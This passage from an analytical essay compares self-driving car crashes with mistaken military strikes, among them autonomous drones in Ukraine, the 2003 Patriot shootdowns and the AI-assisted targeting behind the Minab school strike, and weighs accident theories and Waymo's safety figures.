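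Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Some retellings dropped her "would be", including Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which changed it to "it's the first".

### The right tanks and the wrong wall

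Choosing a target and reaching it are separate tasks, and the drone probably failed only at the second. In the terms used earlier for mistaken strikes, this would be a miss rather than a misidentification. The drone flew into a building, but if it was heading for the propane tanks, it had recognised the kind of object its developers had trained it to attack. The Insider likewise reports that the drone selected a target by itself but could not manoeuvre around the building next to the station.

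People put civilians at risk by deciding to send the drone to a petrol station in a city. Better image recognition would not have saved the three people who died. Better obstacle avoidance might have, but the drone would then have blown up propane tanks at the station, which could easily have killed others. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these test flights at fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres, but they did not know why.

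Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software chose only the aim point, but if the target was the tanks, the software selected them. The US directive on autonomous weapons lets an operator choose a specific group of targets and leave the rest to the weapon, so a lawyer could argue for either reading. The headline's description, "guided entirely by AI", is true of the last part of the flight at most.

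Some experts quoted by Kramer think weapons should be required to carry this kind of software, because an artillery shell can't react to what it is about to hit. That argument depends on the weapon being able to break off an attack. Officials have described the objects the Molniya was programmed to attack, but not any instruction to turn away when people were nearby.

### Libya and Chasiv Yar

The Zaporizhzhia case looks strong compared with the earlier claims. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described fighting there a year earlier, when forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar retreated from Tripoli. The panel said that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and crashes into its target. News outlets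 around the world took the passage as evidence that a robot had killed people on its own.

The panel wrote only that the weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which describes a capability. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 operating that way, and in the same passage it described the weapons as engaging the troops "remotely", which normally implies a person at the controls. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator has to select the target, though it had an interest in saying so and had itself advertised the drone's autonomous features. But photographs of Kargu-2 wreckage can establish only that somebody used the drone in Libya, because the debris looks the same whether an operator controlled the drone or it attacked autonomously.

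The second claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer who says he was involved. In June 2026, New Scientist reported that ten Ukrainian quadcopters had attacked Russian positions about two years earlier, programmed to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which calls the mission a one-off. The drones cut their communication link near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and struck without anyone approving the attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially does not field such weapons.

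Kokhanovskyy is better placed to know than the UN panel was, but he also makes drones, and a story about their abilities could help him sell them. The test would also be hard to check, because a drone that has cut its link sends back no video and leaves no record of an operator's commands. Confirmation would have to come from someone else who watched the attack.

If his account is accurate, the software had to identify almost nothing. A drone set to attack everything in an area does not distinguish civilians from soldiers, so the people who choose the area have to be right that it contains no civilians and no soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

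### Patriot: an aircraft that looked like a missile

A much better documented case of a weapon misclassifying its target involves the Patriot, an American air defence system, rather than a drone. The Patriot has a ground radar, a computer and missile launchers. The computer tracks each object in the sky and classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen.

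The British jet was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it descended, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. Britain's Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The board found that the classification rule was too broad. It was meant to catch many types of anti-radiation missile from around the world, so a jet descending to land could satisfy it. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

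A second check should have caught the mistake. The battery sent a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no reply. The board thought the most likely reason was a power failure in the Tornado's transponder, which the crew may not have been warned about. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the two kinds of query in use. The lack of a reply was poor evidence of a missile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either.

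The soldiers then decided to fire. They had about a minute, believed they were under attack, and had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the air traffic around them. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The missile killed the Tornado's two crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

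On 2 April, another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy Hornet for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The computer had a larger role this time. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, recounts in *Army of None* that the system was in automatic mode but could not fire because its launchers were on standby. When what looked like an incoming ballistic missile appeared on the screen, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. She did not order anyone to fire, but once the launchers were ready, the computer fired automatically.

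The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, that batteries received too little information from other units, and that Patriot operated too automatically, with operators trained to trust the software. That design made sense against a mass missile attack, which leaves no time for discussion. In Iraq, however, the batteries faced only a handful of missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so even very rare misclassifications were likely to kill a friendly crew.

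Both shootdowns depended on a label the computer had attached to a track. The crew in the first case could have questioned the label, but they had learned not to, and they had no second source to compare it with. Officials later described a similar problem in the case of the Iranian school, except that people had written that label years earlier.

### Minab: a school on file as a military base

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. US forces had launched them at a site chosen in advance, and staff on the ground had used software to assemble and check the target list. A Tomahawk is not a drone in the usual sense, and nobody has suggested that its onboard software picked out the school.

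Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April, the county prosecutor gave a final figure of 156, which included a fetus and replaced an earlier official toll of 168. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) reports at least 165 deaths. It also describes three missiles, while officials who spoke to Bloomberg described two.

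The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not released its findings by late September, although members of Congress had demanded them on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The public account therefore rests on officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN and several newspapers.

Accounts of the strike agree that the American target database still listed the school's site as military. The land had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite pictures from 2013 show one compound. By 2016 the school had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A playground and sports markings were also visible from above years before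 the attack.

At least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. That tool was not linked to the database from which the military develops its targets, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry.

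Outdated imagery can't be the whole explanation, although several reports blame it. The Decoder cites a New York Times finding that the pictures were seven years old, which would date them to 2019. That is about three years after the fence went up and the same year the analyst spotted the changes. If these dates are right, the old pictures already contained the evidence that the site was no longer simply a base, but somebody had to look for it.

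### What the staff expected of Maven

The US military built its target list with the help of the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. Maven shows satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence on one screen and helps planners rank possible targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* compares using it to ordering a takeaway, with the system recommending sites it calculates the user would like to hit.

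Accounts differ on how much of the target list came from AI. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was built into Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American officials told the New York Times that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Neither account establishes that a model proposed the school in Minab.

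Maven's effect on speed is easier to establish. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of strikes on Iran, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. Negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly beforehand, so planners had only days to assess and approve the target list. In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing such lists and checking that each target suited the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting.

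Selecting targets faster leads to more errors even if the software itself makes none, because the data it uses can be wrong. If one database entry in a thousand wrongly lists a civilian building as military, a list of 100 targets will usually contain no such building, while a list of 1,000 will contain one on average. Reviewers also have less time to check each target and catch the error.

Some staff at Central Command relied heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times's account of a Bloomberg article published in September. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. It added that nothing showed its software had caused the error.

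Both statements can be true. If Maven was never designed to detect old entries, it did not malfunction when it passed one along, and the staff were relying on a check that did not exist. Palantir's reply rebuts the claim that the software broke down, but it doesn't explain why trained personnel believed that the software checked for stale data, or whether anyone had told them otherwise. A driver who thinks Autopilot will brake for a crossing truck has made a similar mistake about what the system is designed to do.

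People did review the target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) lists intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. The one person left on Central Command's civilian-protection team did not look at the site. If each of the five groups caught a wrong label nine times out of ten and checked independently, all five would miss it only once in 100,000 cases. If they all started from the same database entry and trusted it, five reviews would catch few errors that a single review missed.

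### Did AI cause it?

In March, before most of these details emerged, officials told the New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame and thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Semafor's sources also blamed human analysts. They have a good argument, because people wrote the label, failed to update it and did not pass on the 2019 note, and armed forces made this kind of mistake long before Maven. In 1999, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because US databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

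CNN's reporting in July strengthens the case against the people involved. According to The New Arab, staff ignored warnings in the targeting platform that the intelligence was outdated. Egypt Independent (2026), which carried the CNN report, also says staff bypassed warnings in the database. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days what had gone wrong, because "it was obviously old info".

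This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account. If the system had already warned staff that the entry was old, they had no reason to wait for Maven to tell them. Both reports could still be true if different people saw different screens, or if warnings were so common that staff stopped treating them as information about any particular building. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the entries before the strikes began, which suggests that many others were old too. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the Pentagon's findings.

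The available evidence suggests that AI did not make the original error but probably made it harder to catch. Maven made it possible to attack so many sites that nobody could examine each one closely, and it gave some staff the impression that a person or the software had already done so. This is a weaker claim than "AI bombed a school", and it would hold even if all the software had worked perfectly.

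Software of this kind could also help to prevent such strikes. A program that compared each database entry with recent images might well have detected a playground. The published evidence on Maven's performance is not very encouraging, although it is old. According to Pentagon figures from 2024, quoted by Air Force Times, Maven recognised objects with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the system's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. According to the headline, harm increased when the US introduced AI, but a change in how often or where US forces attacked could also explain the increase.

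After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify the target. Some of the staff had believed they already had roughly this check. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies.

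## Which failures do the car crashes and the mistaken strikes share?

Some of the staff who prepared the Minab strike relied on Maven to catch outdated intelligence, and in Tempe, Uber relied on a safety driver who was looking at her phone. Both relied on a check that wasn't working, so the two disasters can look as if they had the same cause.

Almost any two accidents look alike if described loosely enough, and "communication broke down" fits most of them. A stricter test is whether the same kind of fix would have helped in both cases. Only some of the parallels between the crashes and the strikes pass this test.

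| Failure | Car case | Weapon case | Would the same kind of repair help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong label that later evidence doesn't correct | Tempe: software kept relabelling a pedestrian | Kabul: analysts took each ordinary act for a bomber's | No |
| An out-of-date picture of the world | San Francisco: a robotaxi located a woman from data recorded before it hit her | Minab: a database still listed a school as a base | Partly |
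| Use in unsuitable conditions | Delray Beach: Autopilot on a road with cross traffic | Iraq, 2003: Patriot in a sky full of friendly aircraft | Yes |
| A human check that exists on paper | Tempe: a safety driver looking at her phone | Iraq, 2003: a Patriot crew that had learned to trust the computer | Yes |
| A warning that doesn't reach the person deciding | Tempe: no alert when the one-second delay began | Uruzgan: a pilot didn't relay an analyst's objection | No |
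| A safeguard removed to keep operations smooth | Tempe: Uber switched off the factory emergency braking | Minab: staff bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Yes |
| A false or incomplete first account | San Francisco: Cruise's reports left out the dragging | Kabul: the military reported "no indications" of civilian casualties | Yes |

### Wrong labels and old data

In both Tempe and Kabul, new evidence repeatedly failed to correct a mistake, but for nearly opposite reasons. Uber's software kept discarding Herzberg's tracking history, while the analysts in Kabul kept the whole history and fitted each new observation to a suspicion they had held since the morning. Uber fixed its software by making it keep an object's history, but that would not have helped the analysts, who already gave the history too much weight. "Confirmation bias" is also the wrong name for the software's fault, because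 a tracking program has no suspicion to confirm.

The strikes more closely resemble a less famous crash from March 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised NHTSA on safety, writes that, according to Cruise, a faulty model estimated where the rear of the bus would be from the dimensions of a normal bus. The model also rejected lidar data that had detected the bus correctly. Here an expectation did override a correct observation, much as the drone crew over Uruzgan played down the analysts' report of children. But Cruise's engineers could find and change the code that rejected the lidar data, and a crew's judgment can't be corrected that way.

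Outdated data caused problems mainly for the military. Uber's test cars also relied on stored data, a detailed map of each route, but they continually compared it with what their sensors detected, according to the NTSB. No published account describes a comparable check for the American target database. The database dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entries, and at least two systems in which analysts record remarks on images are not connected to it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff began updating several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year.

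The nearest equivalent among the car cases is the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman. The car's information about her location had been out of date for perhaps a second, while the database entry for the school had been wrong for about ten years. Looking again before acting would have helped in both cases, but it would have taken the strike planners much more work, because someone would have had to study recent images of more than a thousand targets, while the robotaxi already had a camera pointing at the woman's legs.

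Cummings also treats the bus crash as a case of a model going out of date. That seems wrong. San Francisco had run articulated buses for decades, so Cruise's model was incomplete from the start.

### Checks that nobody had checked

Autopilot's failures on roads with cross traffic closely resemble those of the Patriot batteries in 2003. In both cases the automation worked roughly as its designers intended but in a setting that didn't suit it. The Patriot began in the 1960s as a weapon against enemy aeroplanes and only later gained the ability to intercept missiles, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Both organisations also had warnings. Tesla knew about the crash that killed Joshua Brown. The Patriot's system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many exercises, as Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and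 Operational Risk*.

The obvious fix is to use the automation only in conditions that suit it, but people have to understand the restriction. The army put its Patriots on standby because of the first shootdown, but the officer involved in the second apparently didn't realise what taking a battery off standby would do.

The Tempe crash is a poor example of this failure. Uber allowed its software to drive only on mapped routes, at no more than 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or snow, and the crash happened within all these limits. Such limits exclude only dangers somebody has thought of, and Uber had not excluded streets where people cross between junctions.

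Uber's rules also required the safety driver to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. She could have watched the road through the windscreen, but she spent 34 percent of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. The Patriot crew were paying attention, but they had little information except the computer's label and no comparable way to look for themselves.

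In both cases, the organisation assumed a person would catch errors but didn't measure whether anyone did. Airport security services measure this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and counting how many the screeners find. Uber could have done something similar on a closed track, and the army in a simulator. The method would also suit target lists. Under US doctrine, "target vetting", which reviews the intelligence behind a target, is optional. Central Command did vet targets before attacking Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times. If those targets included the school, planting a few errors beforehand might have revealed how little the vetting caught.

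The warnings in Tempe and Uruzgan failed to arrive for different reasons. Even if Uber had programmed an alert for the start of the delay in Tempe, the safety driver would have had 1.2 seconds, barely enough to look up and move her foot, so Uber needed an earlier alert. In Uruzgan, an analyst wrote a warning, and the pilot had more than an hour to pass it on. The ground commander there needed a direct line to the analysts. CNA (2017) warned that military systems which don't work together have long increased the risk of friendly fire and civilian casualties, and that autonomous systems could make this worse. The unlinked note about the school in Minab fits that description much better than the missing alert in Tempe does.

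In both the car crashes and the mistaken strikes, people disabled or bypassed safeguards for similar reasons. Uber wanted to avoid radar interference and false alarms. Before Minab, staff bypassed repeated prompts to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to three people who spoke to CNN, as reported by The New Arab. Because such safeguards often interrupt work but rarely prevent a disaster, the people who deal with them every day mostly notice the interruptions. A rule against switching off a safeguard without replacing it with an equivalent would have helped in both cases, although the evidence for Minab comes from anonymous sources.

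The Pentagon also removed a safeguard, though not to make operations smoother. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of its civilian-protection units, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Review by such a team had become routine but was never mandatory. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

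Insiders soon knew that all three first accounts were false. Cruise's leadership knew by the next morning, and analysts in the Kabul case knew within hours. After Minab, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion, yet in July President Trump still said that nobody might ever be able to say what had happened. An outside body could have corrected all three accounts if it had received the recordings on the first day. Regulators can demand such recordings from a company, but a military can classify its own.

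### Enemies, time and the option of doing nothing

In war, people constantly try to make drones misread a scene, sometimes to protect themselves, while hardly anyone on a road tries to do this to a car. Residents of Zaporizhzhia now cover gas tanks with plastic tarpaulins so that the cameras on Russian drones won't recognise the shape, according to the Slovenian news report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*. Scharre writes that an opponent who can predict how an autonomous system will behave can exploit it, so consistent behaviour, which is desirable in a car, can be a weakness in a weapon.

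Deception also changes how people interpret harmless behaviour. A driver who sees nobody in the road can usually assume that nobody is there, but the crew over Uruzgan saw no rifles and supposed that the passengers had left them in the vehicles, as fighters might have done. Some of what investigators call confirmation bias is a sensible response to an enemy who hides. It becomes a mistake when nothing people could see would count in a suspect's favour.

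More reliable brakes save lives, but a missile is meant to kill, so the effect of making it more reliable depends on the target. A more reliable missile protects bystanders only if the crew has chosen the right target; otherwise, it makes the death of an innocent person more certain.

The cases divide differently by the time available to decide. Uber's software had 5.6 seconds and the first Patriot crew had about a minute, while the Predator crew had three and a half hours and the strike cell in Kabul had eight. This puts the Patriot shootdowns closer to the car crashes than to the drone strikes. In the fast cases, people trusted automation too much and had no time to question it, whereas in the slow ones they failed to question their own interpretation even though they had time.

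Stopping can be dangerous for a self-driving car, although in theory it is a safe default that is often available, as withholding fire is for a drone crew. In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi turning left braked in the middle of a junction because its software wrongly predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn. The Prius hit it, and passengers in both cars were injured. IEEE Spectrum also describes a group of 20 Cruise cars that lost their connection to the company's operations centre and caused a huge traffic jam.

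Not striking is usually the safer default, and it can remain possible until just before impact. During the Kosovo war in 1999, an American weapons officer steering a missile towards a suspected radar in Serbia saw what looked like a church steeple and diverted the missile into an empty field three seconds before impact. But three days after the airport bombing, the team in Kabul thought letting a suspected attacker go was riskier than striking.

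Secrecy limits the comparison. The NTSB published what Uber's software computed from one tenth of a second to the next, whereas the Air Force released one page on the Kabul strike. Car crashes may look more technical, and strikes more human, partly because the public has data logs from the crashes but mostly interviews and transcripts from the strikes.

### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce disasters however careful their operators are. For this to happen, the parts must interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and the system must be "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene.

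His best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. Another valve then opened to release pressure and got stuck open. All this happened in 13 seconds, and the operators took more than two hours to find the stuck valve. Each fault was simple, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

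The Tempe crash fits Perrow's theory only in part. Several failures did combine, and there was no time to act in the last second. Uber had also turned off one safety system because its radars might interfere with those of another, which is the kind of interaction Perrow described. But the main weakness was easy to foresee. Uber trained its safety drivers to expect people crossing between junctions, so its managers could have asked what the software would do when someone crossed there.

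The Kabul strike fits less well because, although the situation was complex, the coupling was loose. General Said told Air & Space Forces Magazine and other reporters that the strike cell was dealing with several threats and tracking several vehicles at once. But nothing that happened in the morning forced the cell to fire in the afternoon, and it could have used the hours in between to find out whose office the car had visited.

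The theory works better for Patriot, as Scharre argues. In his account of the second shootdown, the computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The interceptor then hit a nearby American jet, a Hornet, which the computer may never have mislabelled. Army investigators could not establish why the interceptor hit it. It is hard to see how a planner could have predicted that sequence.

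### Organisations that rarely fail

Another group of researchers, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, asked instead why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, among others. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing. These "high-reliability organisations" treat small errors as warnings, keep backups for important functions, and let the person who knows most make the decision, whatever their rank.

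Uber's test division did almost none of this. The NTSB judged it against a related standard, the safety management system, and found deficiencies in all four parts: written policies, a way of finding and controlling risks, continuing checks that the controls work, and training and communication that promote safety.

High-reliability theory would predict trouble when the people with the best view of the video have the least say, as they did in Kabul. Some evidence suggests that armed forces can do better. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan took more account of risks to civilians when planning operations, and tried to establish what normal life looked like in an area before judging what was suspicious. CNA found that these efforts reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. They didn't prevent the Uruzgan attack in February 2010.

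One difficulty with this theory is that investigators can nearly always find a poor safety culture after an accident, because they look for one. Its supporters also have to explain why the American military, which runs the carriers that helped inspire it, did so badly in Kabul. The most likely reason is poor feedback, since people can't learn from small errors that look like successes. A carrier crew handles many landings a day, and everyone on deck can see when one goes wrong. But a strike cell may kill the wrong man and see what it expected to see, as in Kabul, where officials took the fireball as proof of a bomb.

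*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) examines how software contributes to military accidents and argues that both schools overlook how armed forces acquire it. Militaries often hire contractors to write the software and give the soldiers who will use it little say, so an accident may begin with design decisions made decades earlier. The paper supports this argument with four cases, including the Patriot shootdowns and the 1988 case in which the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Uber had a similar gap between users and programmers, even though it wrote its own software. The Kabul strike provides little evidence for the theory, since no published account blames the software.

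### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes a broader approach in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), treating safety as a problem of control. Every controller, whether it is a program, a driver or a government agency, acts on a model of the thing it controls and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. Even if no component breaks, an accident can happen when the model is wrong and the feedback that would correct it is missing, late or ignored.

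The Tempe crash can be described in terms of faulty models at every level. The software mispredicted where Herzberg was going, and the safety driver apparently misjudged how much the software could handle. Her managers assumed that she was watching the road and rarely checked the footage that would have shown she wasn't. Arizona, which was supposed to oversee the testing, knew very little about Uber's operation because companies that kept a person in the car didn't have to apply for permission or submit a safety statement.

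In Kabul, the strike cell had a wrong model of Ahmadi, and the supporting analysts could correct it mainly through a chat window. Senior commanders relied on the cell for their own understanding of the situation. The approach also explains how both disasters could happen while the equipment worked.

Leveson's approach also discourages blaming whoever acted last. Cummings notes that NHTSA described the driver's error as the last event in the chain leading to a crash and wrote that readers should not take it for the cause. Supporters of automated cars still often cite NHTSA's statistic as evidence that drivers cause 94 percent of crashes.

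This theory describes what Tempe and Kabul have in common better than the others compared here. Its weakness is that it can describe almost any accident after the event. Investigators can use it to look for missing feedback, but it doesn't explain why people dismiss feedback they do receive, as the crew over Uruzgan did. Explaining that still requires a theory of how people think, such as confirmation bias.

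### Many weapons with one flaw

Scharre's main concern in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* is how much damage a weapon can do before somebody stops it. He argues that this depends on what the weapon does, where it operates and how long a person needs to correct it. He compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the crew firing it already suspects is there. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both mistake civilian radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find a wrong target. An autonomous drone with the same fault and several missiles could keep firing at wrong targets until it ran out.

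Shared software adds a further danger, which engineers call a common-cause failure: one flaw can make many weapons fail at once. Suppose a hundred weapons encounter the same unusual situation. If a hundred crews each have an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly firing, there will be one wrong shot on average, and more than five would be extremely rare. Now suppose the weapons share a program that has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that makes them all wrongly fire in this situation. The average is still one wrong shot, but there is a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of a hundred.

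According to the NTSB, the other Volvos of the same model in Uber's fleet ran the same system as the car in the Tempe crash, so they all had the same flaw.

Members of a strike cell share the same briefing, video and commander, and in Kabul they made the same mistake. Scharre expects human error to vary, because different people in the same situation tend to reach different conclusions. That is plausible for a thousand crews working separately, but less so for a single cell. The Minab case also shows that a common-cause failure doesn't require an autonomous weapon, since one wrong database entry misled every group that relied on it.

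Scharre's best example of a person acting as a fail-safe is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported five American nuclear missiles in September 1983. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, Petrov had a reason for doubt that didn't come from the computer.

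CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argues that common fears about such weapons ignore the larger process in which armed forces use them, and that the feared risks are actually low. It is right that the process matters. In Zaporizhzhia, for example, people apparently decided to send a drone to a petrol station before any software chose its aim point. But a larger process reduces risk only if it catches errors, and the many people involved in Uruzgan and Minab did not prevent those mistaken strikes.

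Newer weapons may also be harder to fix than Patriot was. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) explains that older systems follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why a given input led to a given action. That let a British board identify the overly broad rule that matched a descending jet. A neural network trained on images contains no such rule, so investigators may be unable to find out why a drone attacked its target.

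### Do self-driving cars warn us about other AI?

In *Deploying AI*, Cummings applies the lessons of the car crashes to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker". The software in a self-driving car and a large language model both make statistical guesses based on their training data, and in her view neither understands the situation it is in. She therefore expects the problems of self-driving cars to appear in other AI systems.

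She names five problems. Human error moves from the driver to the programmer. Failures take forms that nobody predicted, such as "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason. Statistical estimates can't replace judgement when information is missing. Models need constant maintenance because the world changes. A machine that behaves acceptably on its own can still disrupt its surroundings, as stalled robotaxis did when they blocked streets. She wants more government oversight but explicitly rejects a ban.

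Her 2023 claim that language models cannot cope with missing information or tell whether their own estimates are good enough is dated, because it describes much weaker models than today's. Her point about maintenance has held up better, but it isn't specific to AI, since the outdated entry for the school in Minab was in an ordinary database.

The best reply to Cummings is that driving leaves unusually little room for error. A car has to act within a second or two, cannot undo the action, and sometimes has nowhere safe to stop. Most other AI systems produce text, recommendations or code that somebody can examine, test and reject, so the same error rate would do much less harm. Cummings also underrates an advantage of moving errors from drivers to programmers. A company that finds a flaw in its code can correct it in every car, whereas a driver who learns from a crash improves only their own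 driving.

This reply is convincing for a program that drafts letters but weaker for software that helps choose targets. Maven also produced recommendations, but the pace of the attack on Iran left staff much less time to catch a mistake than the reply assumes.

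## What do the numbers say about how reliable these systems are?

A single crash can show how a system fails, but not how often. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, meaning the miles driven or the strikes carried out. Waymo publishes both figures for its robotaxis. No armed force publishes both for its drones, so the evidence about them is much weaker.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

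By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with those it would expect human drivers to have over the same distance in the same places. The comparison includes crashes that other people caused. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

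| Kind of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, and a fleet whose true average was closer to nine could have had only three by chance. Even at that average, the reduction would be about 85 percent.

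The "expected" column depends on how Waymo builds its human benchmark. Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the areas it serves, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. For the any-injury row, it also allows for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32 percent of injury crashes. This correction raises the benchmark by nearly half, from about 2.6 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without it, Waymo's reduction would still be 74 percent, instead of 82.

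Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the figure of one crash in 200 miles.

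The human crash rate used as a benchmark varies much more from city to city than Waymo's rate does. Waymo's cars had between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in all five places, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is 90 percent below the benchmark in San Francisco and 65 percent below it in Los Angeles, mostly because the benchmarks differ, so the reduction in one city is a poor guide to what would happen in another.

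### What the comparison leaves out

The record covers only surface streets. Waymo has driven some miles on freeways, but it paused that service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. None of the five places gets much snow. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, because the estimates of human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than other cars do, the comparison makes Waymo look worse than it is.

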